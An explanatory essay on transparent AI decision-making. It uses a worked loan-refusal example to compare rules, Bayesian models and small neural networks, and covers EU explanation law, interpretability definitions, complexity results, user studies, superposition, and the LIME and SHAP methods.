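# Transparent decision-making as a design goal for AI, and how far current deep learning is from it

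## How rules, probabilities and neural networks reach a decision

The aim of transparent decision-making in artificial intelligence (AI) is to build systems whose decisions people can read, trace and correct. This aim predates current AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote "expert systems" as long lists of rules, and users could often ask which rule had produced an answer. Most prominent AI systems today are deep networks, which learn their behaviour from data and store it as very large tables of numbers. Some researchers and companies think this makes the networks' decisions opaque, and want to build on explicit rules or probabilities instead. One such proposal is active inference, in which a program keeps a model of its surroundings and chooses plans by what it expects to observe. Critics of these approaches reply that explicit models also become hard to follow as they grow, and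 that researchers have begun to read parts of deep networks.

The disagreement is about what happens between the input and the decision, which a hypothetical loan application can illustrate in a form simple enough to work through by hand. A lender tries three systems on an applicant who has missed one payment in the past year and owes 80% of her yearly income.

### The rule

One system has a single rule, which is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year and whose debt is more than half of their yearly income. The program checks whether the applicant missed a payment (yes) and whether her debt, at 80% of her yearly income, is above the 50% limit (yes), then returns a refusal.

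This is a symbolic system, a program that decides by applying explicit rules or running explicit code over named facts. A person chose the names "missed payment" and "debt", which mean the same in the program as in the lender's office. The reason for the refusal is also its cause. If the lender raises the limit from half of income to nine-tenths, this applicant gets her loan, and the lender can work out beforehand who else will.

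A readable rule can still be a bad one. Whoever set the limit at half of income may have had no evidence for it, and the rule treats an applicant who owes 51% of income quite differently from one who owes 49%. It also doesn't estimate how likely the applicant is to default.

### The probability

The probabilistic model starts from the prior probability of default, which is the estimate before anyone looks at the applicant's own history. Here it is 10%, the share of borrowers in the lender's records who defaulted. The records also show a missed payment for 60% of borrowers who later defaulted and 15% of those who repaid.

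Take 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 100 who defaulted, 60 had missed a payment; of the 900 who repaid, 135 had. That makes 195 people with a missed payment, and 60 of them defaulted, which is 31%. This is the posterior probability, the estimate after the evidence. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(default | missed) = P(missed | default) × P(default) ÷ P(missed)

Here P(default | missed) is the probability of default given a missed payment. Substituting the numbers gives 0.60 × 0.10 ÷ 0.195, or about 31%. For an applicant with no missed payments, the same method gives 0.40 × 0.10 ÷ 0.805, or about 5%.

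The lender turns the probability into a decision by comparing it with a limit. It refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 25%, so it refuses this one. That limit makes sense for a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because at a risk of 25% the expected loss equals the expected gain. The estimate of risk and the ratio of loss to gain are separate numbers here, so a critic can dispute one and accept the other.

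The model does not yet include her debt. Adding it requires another pair of figures and, less obviously, an assumption. Suppose high debt is twice as common among defaulters as among others. If debt and missed payments are unrelated within each group, her odds of default double from 4:9 to 8:9, and her risk rises to 47%. But people with heavy debts probably miss more payments, in which case the model counts much the same evidence twice and 47% is too high. Anyone who reads the model can find and question that assumption, but they can't tell whether it holds just by reading the model.

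Systems like this are called probabilistic because they represent uncertainty as probabilities, which they update by explicit calculation. The loan model is also a very small generative model, meaning that it assigns probabilities to hidden causes (whether she will default) and to the observations they produce (a missed payment).

### The neural network

A neural network takes the same facts as numbers: 1 for a missed payment, 0 for none, and 0.8 for the debt. It multiplies them by factors called weights, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a threshold function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Then it does much the same again with what comes out. The lender's network has two middle numbers, A and B:

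A = threshold(1.2 × missed − 0.7 × debt + 0.3)

B = threshold(−0.8 × missed + 3.0 × debt − 0.4)

score = 2 × A + 1 × B − 2.6

The lender refuses an applicant when the score is above zero. For this applicant, A is 0.94, B is 1.20 and the score is 0.48, so the lender refuses her, as before. Running the network on other applicants is more instructive.

| Missed payment | Debt as share of income | A | B | Score | Decision |
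|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 0.48 | refuse |
| no | 0.8 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.60 | lend |
| yes | 0.4 | 1.22 | 0 | −0.16 | lend |
| yes | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.40 | refuse |

The calculation uses the middle numbers, A and B, but nobody has given them a meaning, and a person who wants one has to look for it. "Debt risk" is a poor name for B, which grows with debt and pushes the score towards refusal but also rises from 1.20 to 2.00 when the missed payment is removed. A is no easier to name. Even the size of these numbers is arbitrary. If the weights and the constant that produce A are doubled, and the weight on A in the last line is halved, every possible applicant keeps exactly the same score, although A becomes 1.88 for this one.

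The bottom row of the table shows a fault. The network refuses a loan to someone with a missed payment and no debt, but would lend to the same person if they owed 40% of their income. Few people would spot this from the nine numbers alone, but the network is small enough to find it with some algebra. After a missed payment, the network refuses when debt is below about 29% of income, lends from there up to 50%, and refuses again above that. Nobody can do that algebra by hand for a network with thousands of inputs and millions of weights.

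In a working network no person picks the weights. They come from training. A program starts with random weights, runs the records of past loans through the network, and measures the error, the gap between the scores and what borrowers in fact did. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

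It repeats this many times. The error depends only on the final score, so any middle numbers that lead to good scores will do, whether or not they match something a loan officer would recognise. A second run starting from different random weights will usually end with different middle numbers.

Each round of multiplying, adding and thresholding is a layer. A deep network has many layers of these simple units, with connection strengths (the weights) learned from data, and training such networks is called deep learning. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are deep networks too, and the largest have many billions of weights. Engineers first train them to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. To generate text, the network gives a probability to each possible next piece, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs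 again. A lender could describe the applicant to a language model in plain English and get back a verdict with a paragraph of reasons, but the same arithmetic would produce both the verdict and the reasons.

The three approaches overlap. All of them can involve learning from data, since some programs derive rules from it and the lender got its 60% from past loans. Many neural networks also turn their final score into a probability. For transparency, the important difference is whether the quantities between input and decision have a meaning that someone can state and check. EU law now draws a rougher distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, sorts systems by technology to determine which bodies are competent to assess them. It puts "symbolic AI and expert systems" in one category and machine learning in another, and has no separate category for probabilistic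 models.

### Who asks for reasons

The refused applicant has the most obvious claim to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without some insight into a decision, people cannot tell whether it was justified, find errors or discrimination in it, or challenge it. A business manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. What the applicant needs to know depends on what she plans to do next. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that people can use a right to correct errors only if they can see the errors, and a right against discrimination only if they can see which factors went into the decision. If the applicant was refused over a missed payment that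 was really a bank's mistake, she only needs to be told that the missed payment was the reason.

A doctor with a risk score on the screen or an operator with an alarm must act, often quickly, and needs to know whether to trust the output in this case. A doctor who can see that a score rests on a blood test from the wrong patient will throw the score out, but could not learn of the error from general accuracy figures.

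Auditors care more about the pattern across applicants than about any one applicant. They want to know whether the lender applied its declared policy, whether some group fares worse under it, and whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct a decision from last year. Finally, developers look for faults like the one in the bottom row of the table. When they find one, they need to know which part to change and what else will change with it. Both are easy to work out for the rule, but in the network any change to the weights behind A also alters the scores of many other applicants.

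### What the law requires

The main duty for automated credit decisions in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month has done much to define that duty. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then asked what the company had to hand over.

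The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The firm cannot just give her an algorithm, because that would not be concise or intelligible enough. If it claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

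The loan example shows how much this leaves open. The lender could send the applicant the nine numbers of its network, but they would not help her understand the decision. It could also truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. The lender can find this out just by running the network again, without knowing what A and B stand for. It could also truthfully tell her that a debt of 40% of income would have been low enough, but if she takes this as advice to pay off all her debt, she will run into the fault shown in the bottom row.

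An earlier judgment, the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, settled who owes the duty when one firm computes the credit score and another signs the contract. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision where the other company "draws strongly" on it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written after the amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, describes proposed amendments to the GDPR as still under negotiation.

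The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for judging people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the supplier must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give its tested accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for explaining its output. The article does not prescribe any kind of model.

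The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a deployer's decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It would probably add most where an employee makes the decision using a system's score, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing.

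As of October 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A credit-scoring system put on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless.

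It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is outside the chapter sections that the Omnibus postponed, and the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application beginning in August 2026 as planned. But the Omnibus did postpone the provision that defines which systems are high-risk. In a presentation on the 2025 proposal, the Council of the EU concluded both that no system counts as high-risk until that definition applies and that duties elsewhere in the Act, including Article 86, "may already apply". Given this uncertainty, an applicant refused a loan this autumn would do better to rely on the GDPR.

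## What a transparent decision has to provide

EU law entitles the refused applicant to a clear explanation, but it does not specify how a system must work internally for a true explanation to be possible. Researchers studying this question use four overlapping terms, which they do not all define the same way.

### Disclosure, explainability, interpretability, transparency

Disclosure means telling people that AI is involved. A lender that adds the line "an automated system assessed your application" to its letters has disclosed its use of AI, but the applicant still doesn't know why she was refused a loan. Disclosure takes little effort, and it can count as transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft standard from the IEEE, an international engineering association, under which a robot reaches the lowest grade of transparency towards the general public by identifying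 itself as a machine.

Explainability usually means that someone can produce an account of a decision, which need not come from the model that made it. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, the legal scholar and philosopher Boris Babic and his colleagues describe explainable AI as finding a readable function that closely matches the outputs of a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow. The black box still makes the decisions. The lender could fit a short rule to its network's past refusals and quote the rule in its letters. That would be a post-hoc explanation, an account produced by a second method after the model has decided.

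Interpretability is a property of the model itself, so a person can understand how an interpretable model works without a second method to explain it. *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on more readable neural networks, describes interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one. But usage varies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and the IEEE draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

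Transparency is the broadest of the four words. The IEEE draft defines it as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and in a form that is meaningful to that person. So a log file that is transparent to an engineer can be useless to the applicant.

### Models, parts, code and single runs

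In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three things a person might understand about a model.

A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The lender's neural network has only nine numbers, so anyone with a pencil can calculate the score of 0.48 from the applicant's missed payment and debt in a couple of minutes. Neural networks lose simulatability as they get larger, and so do other kinds of model. Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be easier to work through than an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a flow chart of questions that ends in a decision).

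Decomposability means that every input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The lender's network doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can say what A and B are. Lipton warns that parts can also look more meaningful than they are. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

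Lipton's last sense of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single solution, but Lipton wrote that deep learning had no comparable guarantee. The lender's probabilistic model is simple in this respect because training it consists of counting past borrowers.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, treats the three properties as nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The loan network looks like a counterexample, at least if working through the arithmetic counts as simulating, because a person can calculate its decision without being able to say what any of the middle steps mean.

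All three senses are about the model, but the program that runs the model can also go wrong. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, therefore distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm (functional transparency), of the code (structural transparency), and of what happened in one particular run (run transparency). Even if everyone knows the lender's rule, a programmer may have compared debt with monthly income instead of yearly income, and finding that mistake requires understanding the code. If the code is right but a bank reported a missed payment that never happened, the fault is in the data for that run. Hardware can also fail. Creel describes cosmic rays corrupting the data stored on balloon-borne telescopes, an error that studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

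Creel argues, against Lipton, that following one input to one output does not make a whole program transparent, because the path traced might be one that leads straight to an error message. The applicant may need only her own path, but an auditor needs the others too. Creel adds that a person could trace a small neural network's response to an image, neuron by neuron, and still not know why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

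### Five requirements and their tests

The applicant needs more than these schemes cover. The explanation she gets for her refusal could be easy to follow but false, or true but no help in changing anything. Lipton notes that people can contest a decision only if its explanation rests on claims that can be shown to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are. He found little research on this. The applicant would also want to know the system's confidence in its decision. These demands amount to five requirements, and a decision is transparent if it meets them all.

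| Requirement | Meaning | A test that a system can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | Each quantity used in the decision has a meaning that a person can state and check | People who know only the stated meaning predict how the quantity will move when an input changes |
| Traceable steps | A person can follow the route from input to decision in reasonable time | Someone with the input and the model reproduces the decision within a set time |
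| Faithful explanation | The account of a decision names what in fact produced it | Changing what the account names changes the decision, and changing what it leaves out does not |
| Stated uncertainty | The system says how sure it is, and of what, and the figure matches its record | Of the cases with a stated risk of 30%, about 30% end in default |
| Correctability | Changing a part changes later decisions in the way its meaning predicts | Someone writes down which decisions will change, makes the change and compares |

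The rule and the probabilistic model both have readable parts. Anyone can check a missed payment against a bank statement, or recount the records behind the 60%. The network's B fails the test if it is named "debt risk", because few people would predict that removing the missed payment raises it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that used roughly this kind of test, asking people how a formula behaves as one of its variables changes and what output it gives for a particular input. It also notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability or decomposability.

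All three loan systems, including the network, have traceable steps. This requirement only becomes hard to meet as systems grow, and the time limit has to suit whoever is doing the tracing, since an auditor might have a week but a doctor only a minute.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the lender writes in its letter. If the network refused the applicant and the lender gives her missed payment as the reason, it is true that she would get the loan without the missed payment. But she would also get it if her debt were cut to 40% of her income, so a complete explanation has to name both facts. Telling her that her debt was "too high" is worse, because the network would still refuse her if she had no debt. If the simple probabilistic model made the decision, any explanation that mentions debt is false, however sensible it sounds, because that model has no variable for debt.

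The rule gives no measure of uncertainty. The network currently doesn't either, because its score of 0.48 is not a probability, though the lender could add a step to convert it into one. The probabilistic model gives a 31% risk, which the lender can check against how many borrowers actually defaulted. Suppose the lender adds her debt to the model, gets 47%, and then finds that only 38% of such people in its old records defaulted. This check catches the double counting, which nobody could confirm just by reading the model. But a lender that refuses everyone above 25% never learns whether those people would have repaid, so it must rely on older records or lend to some of them anyway. The 31% also covers only the chance of default among people like those in the records, not the chance that today's borrowers are different.

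The systems differ most clearly in how easily they can be corrected. Suppose the lender finds a counting error, and 20% of good borrowers have missed a payment, not 15%. Anyone can work out beforehand that the risk falls from 31% to exactly 25%. Since the lender refuses only above 25%, this applicant now gets her loan. Now suppose the lender wants the network to stop refusing people who missed a payment but owe nothing. Lowering the weight on A in the last line from 2 to 1.7 achieves this, because their score falls from 0.40 to −0.05. But the same change gives loans to people with a missed payment who owe between 50% and about 69% of their income, whom the network used to refuse. Nobody could have predicted this from the meaning of A, because A has no stated meaning.

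A decision can pass all these tests and still be a poor one. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes an older and stricter requirement from the computer scientist William Swartout, who wanted an expert system to justify its actions by the principles of its field. The lender's limit of half of income is readable but could fail that requirement, and transparency lets a critic notice if it does.

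### How published lists compare

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Doug Lenat led the Cyc project, which stores common-sense knowledge as explicit logic, and Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of deep learning. Many of the capabilities concern competence, such as analogy, speed and breadth of knowledge, but several overlap with the five requirements.

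Lenat and Marcus require more of an explanation than traceable steps. Someone who keeps asking "why is that?" should eventually reach first principles or given facts, and every fact and rule of thumb on the way should have a known source. The lender would have to show both its 60% figure and the records it came from. Lenat and Marcus do not list faithfulness separately, perhaps because in a logic-based system the recounted steps are normally the ones that produced the answer.

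They also want a system to revise its own conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical uses, to tell people that it is withdrawing an earlier answer. This is related to correctability, which requires that a person can change a part of the system and predict the result. Their requirement on uncertainty is looser. A system should have a realistic picture of what it knows and should not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported claims, but they set no figure that someone could check against a record.

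The IEEE draft is closer to an inspection scheme. It grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version for robots. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation of how the robot behaves. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?". The draft leaves level 5 undefined for this group.

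The scale for accident investigators is different. Level 1 requires a device that records the scene around the robot, and level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions to the log, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 requires tools for displaying all this. Winfield and colleagues grade an imaginary robot teddy bear, which reaches level 2 for both users and investigators. It has a manual, an online guide and a log of its inputs and outputs, but no function that gives reasons. It still complies, because level 1 for a single group is enough. For this reason, they consider it misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and want makers to publish the grade for each group.

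An inspector decides whether each feature is present or absent, but the draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, which is harder to check than the presence of a "why" button. The working group argued over whether a log was enough or whether people needed an explanation in context, which could introduce errors of its own. A log is a record of the computation that made the decision, while an explanation is a report, a later account of it by some process. On the IEEE ladder, investigators mostly get records and users mostly get reports.

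The IEEE has since published the standard as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the aim of "measurable, testable levels of transparency".

### Making "explain this decision" exact

A request to explain a decision can mean several things. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turns such requests into exact questions and works out how hard each is for a computer to answer. In its example, a journal's program rejects a paper. The editor might tell the author that the program would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor might say that the program rejects any paper over 10 pages in type smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains, or that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite the journal.

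To make such answers precise, Barceló and colleagues limit themselves to models that take yes-or-no facts and return a yes-or-no decision. Call the model M and the applicant's list of facts x. Two of their questions, given a number k, are:

- Smallest change: is there a list of facts y that differs from x in at most k places and for which M(y) ≠ M(x)?
- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k facts in x such that everyone who shares those facts gets the decision M(x)?

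They also study how hard it is to check whether a given set of facts is sufficient and to count how many possible applicants who share certain facts would be accepted.

In the loan example, the applicant missed a payment and owes more than half of her income. Under the lender's rule, changing either fact gets her the loan, so the smallest change that reverses the refusal is one fact, while the smallest sufficient reason for it includes both. Under the simple probabilistic model, the missed payment is sufficient on its own. Asking these questions shows that the two systems refuse her for different reasons.

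The answers also guarantee different things. A smallest change describes one other applicant who would get the loan, but an applicant who goes further and, say, pays off all her debt might still be refused. A sufficient reason guarantees the same decision for every applicant who shares the listed facts.

Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion possible applicants, so a computer needs a faster method than checking each one. In the table below, "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, it is similarly hard to prove that no counterexample exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems should stay hard even for a machine that could solve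 NP problems instantly, and #P-complete problems are hard counting problems.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that fixes it | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set of facts fixes it | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many cases with given facts get a yes | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

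The smallest change that would reverse a decision is easy to find in a linear model, because each fact raises or lowers the total by a known amount. The computer ranks the applicant's facts by how strongly they support the current decision, then flips them, strongest first, until the decision changes. In a decision tree, it works upwards from the final decisions, noting at each question how few facts would have to change to reach a different outcome. There is no such order to follow in a neural network. Barceló and colleagues prove that a network can imitate any logical circuit, so questions about networks can be as hard as questions about logic in general.

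Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for trees than for linear models. The facts on the applicant's own path through the tree always fix the decision, but a smaller set, perhaps drawn from other branches, may do so as well, and the smallest such set is hard to find. Counting the accepted cases is easier for trees, because a computer can add them up branch by branch. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that clear a threshold, which is a known hard problem. Neural networks never do better than trees or linear models, though they tie with linear models on exact counting. A computer can quickly estimate the count for a linear model to any chosen precision, but under standard assumptions this is impossible for networks.

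Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a restricted type of network, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming a plausible but unproved claim in complexity theory.

These results describe the worst case, so an individual network may be much easier than the table suggests. They also measure computing effort, not human understanding. A tree with a million branches is rated "fast" in three of the four rows, though nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues say their notion of interpretability is not definitive, but researchers have kept using their questions. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies them to models that add up a separate contribution from each input, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies them to combinations of models. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites the results on trees and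 networks as among the earliest in the field.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

All of this takes work and may reduce accuracy, so it is reasonable to doubt that people need it. London argues that in medicine tested reliability can be enough. Another of London's essays, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that medical professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If an opaque tool is right for 95% of patients and a readable one for 93%, the readable one gives 200 more wrong answers per 10,000 patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that some authors call the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice".

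Lipton remarks that humans don't have any of his three forms of transparency either, and that people may explain their decisions through a different process from the one they used to make them. Lenat and Marcus concede that their demand for explanation is stricter than what people usually expect of each other, though they think such a demand is normal in science and in important decisions about health or money.

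I think the double-standard objection is weaker than it seems. In Lipton's own example, institutions credited admissions decisions to virtues like "leadership", and these explanations often hid racial or gender discrimination. That is a reason to want better explanations from machines than people give. A lender can also choose which program to buy, whereas nobody can redesign a loan officer's brain.

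The reliability argument is harder to answer, because it is right wherever the tests resemble the conditions of use. But conditions change, sometimes because of the system itself. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, since hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and a test on similar records would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' risk low. Someone who can read the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why.

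Tests can also miss rare faults. Suppose one loan applicant in 200 has a missed payment and debts below 29% of income, and the network wrongly refuses all of these applicants. Its accuracy drops by half a percentage point, which nobody is likely to investigate. Creel gives a real example from cosmology, where scientists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the outputs, and discovered previously unknown coding errors. Because comparing outputs revealed the errors, the example supports more inventive testing at least as much as it supports readable code.

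Another reply, from Hatherley and colleagues, is that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate tool that doctors ignore helps no patients. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and opposes black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not every medical tool that lacks an explanation. That distinction seems sensible, since a clinician who checks each output can catch some of the errors that earlier tests missed.

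### Whether readable models help their users

A readable model may not make it easier for a clinician or loan officer to notice errors. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on accountability for algorithms, questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested part of this question in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people.

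Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, either with help from a linear model or without it. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. A clear version showed its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while a black-box version showed only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the versions gave the same rounded predictions in almost every case, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model looked.

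In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear model that used two facts were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the black box that used eight. On ordinary apartments, people with any model did better than people without one, and would have done better still by copying the model's answer.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who saw the clear model corrected this error less than people who saw the black box did (p = 0.003). A gap this large would arise about 3 times in 1,000 if clarity made no difference. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

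The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Users of the clear model again did worse than users of the black box when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference between the two groups when there was one.

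The participants were members of the public working on one task with one kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. But being able to read the clear model's parts and trace its steps did not make its users notice a large mistake. It did help the researchers, who saw from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the misleading apartments accordingly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, alerting them to unusual cases, and showing the model's workings only on request.

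## Why current deep networks do not provide it

The lender's network has no readable parts because nobody can say what its middle numbers, A and B, stand for. We can sometimes interpret such a number, called a unit, by watching it over thousands of inputs and naming it after whatever makes it large. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected language networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

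Many units in a deep network respond to several unrelated things. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names, depending on the context. A network can also spread one concept over many units, as Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986.

### Three facts in two units

A network can work well even if none of its units has a meaning of its own. Suppose a lender's network has to pass three facts about an applicant through a layer with only two units, X and Y: she missed a payment, she is self-employed, and she recently moved house. The network can give each fact a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart, like clock hands pointing to 12, 4 and 8.

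Each true fact adds its direction to the two units. A missed payment adds 1 to X and nothing to Y. Self-employment adds −0.5 to X and 0.87 to Y, and a recent move adds −0.5 to X and −0.87 to Y. To read a fact back, the next layer multiplies X and Y by that fact's own pair of numbers and adds the results. For a recent move, this is:

reading = −0.5 × X − 0.87 × Y

| True facts | X | Y | Reading: missed payment | Reading: self-employed | Reading: moved |
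|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| self-employed | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| moved | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| missed payment, self-employed | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one fact is true, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The threshold function sets the negative readings to zero, so the next layer recovers the fact exactly. When two facts are true, their readings are 0.5 each and the third is −1, so the next layer gets the right facts at half strength. When all three are true, the directions cancel out, and the applicant looks the same as someone for whom none are true.

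The scheme therefore works when the facts are rarely true together. If each fact independently holds for 5% of applicants, 95% of the applicants with at least one of these facts have exactly one. If each holds for half of applicants, that share falls to 43%.

Researchers call a property that a network represents, such as a missed payment, a feature. They call this way of storing more features than there are units superposition. Superposition makes the network hard to read and hard to change. X can't be named "missed payment", because it also falls by 0.5 when an applicant is self-employed or has moved. If the lender raises the next layer's weight on X by 0.2, the score rises by 0.2 for people who have only missed a payment, but falls by 0.1 for people who are only self-employed or have only moved.

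Real networks behave roughly as this account predicts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in small artificial networks, predicts that rare features share units more than common features do. In the image network InceptionV1, units with several meanings are more common in the later layers, which handle rarer features like floppy ears, than in the early layers, which handle common ones like edges. But the paper expresses much less confidence that real networks share the neat geometry of its small models, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

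### Explaining a decision from outside

A lender who cannot read the units can study how the output responds to the inputs. Most post-hoc explanation methods do this. The loan network is small enough to work through three well-known ones by hand for the refused applicant, who has a missed payment, debt equal to 80% of her income and a score of 0.48.

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, matters to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is the change in the score per unit change in one input. The gradient for this applicant's debt is 1.6, so extra debt worth 10% of her income would add 0.16 to her score. This is only true near her own figures. For an applicant with a missed payment and no debt, the gradient is −1.4, so taking on debt would lower the score.

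LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one case. The program makes many variations of the applicant, runs the network on each, and fits the linear model to the scores, giving the closest variations the most weight. The model's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how far the variations range. If the program varies only her debt, between 40% and 120% of her income, the fitted line has a slope of 1.6. If it varies her debt evenly from 0% to 80% and counts every variation equally, the slope is 0.1, and debt hardly seems to matter.

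SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It starts from a comparison applicant, for example one with no missed payment and no debt, whose score is −2.00. It then adds the real applicant's facts in every possible order:

| Order | Missed payment adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment first | 2.40 | 0.08 |
| debt first | 1.08 | 1.40 |
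| average | 1.74 | 0.74 |

The averages add up to 2.48, the exact difference between the two applicants' scores. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the averages.

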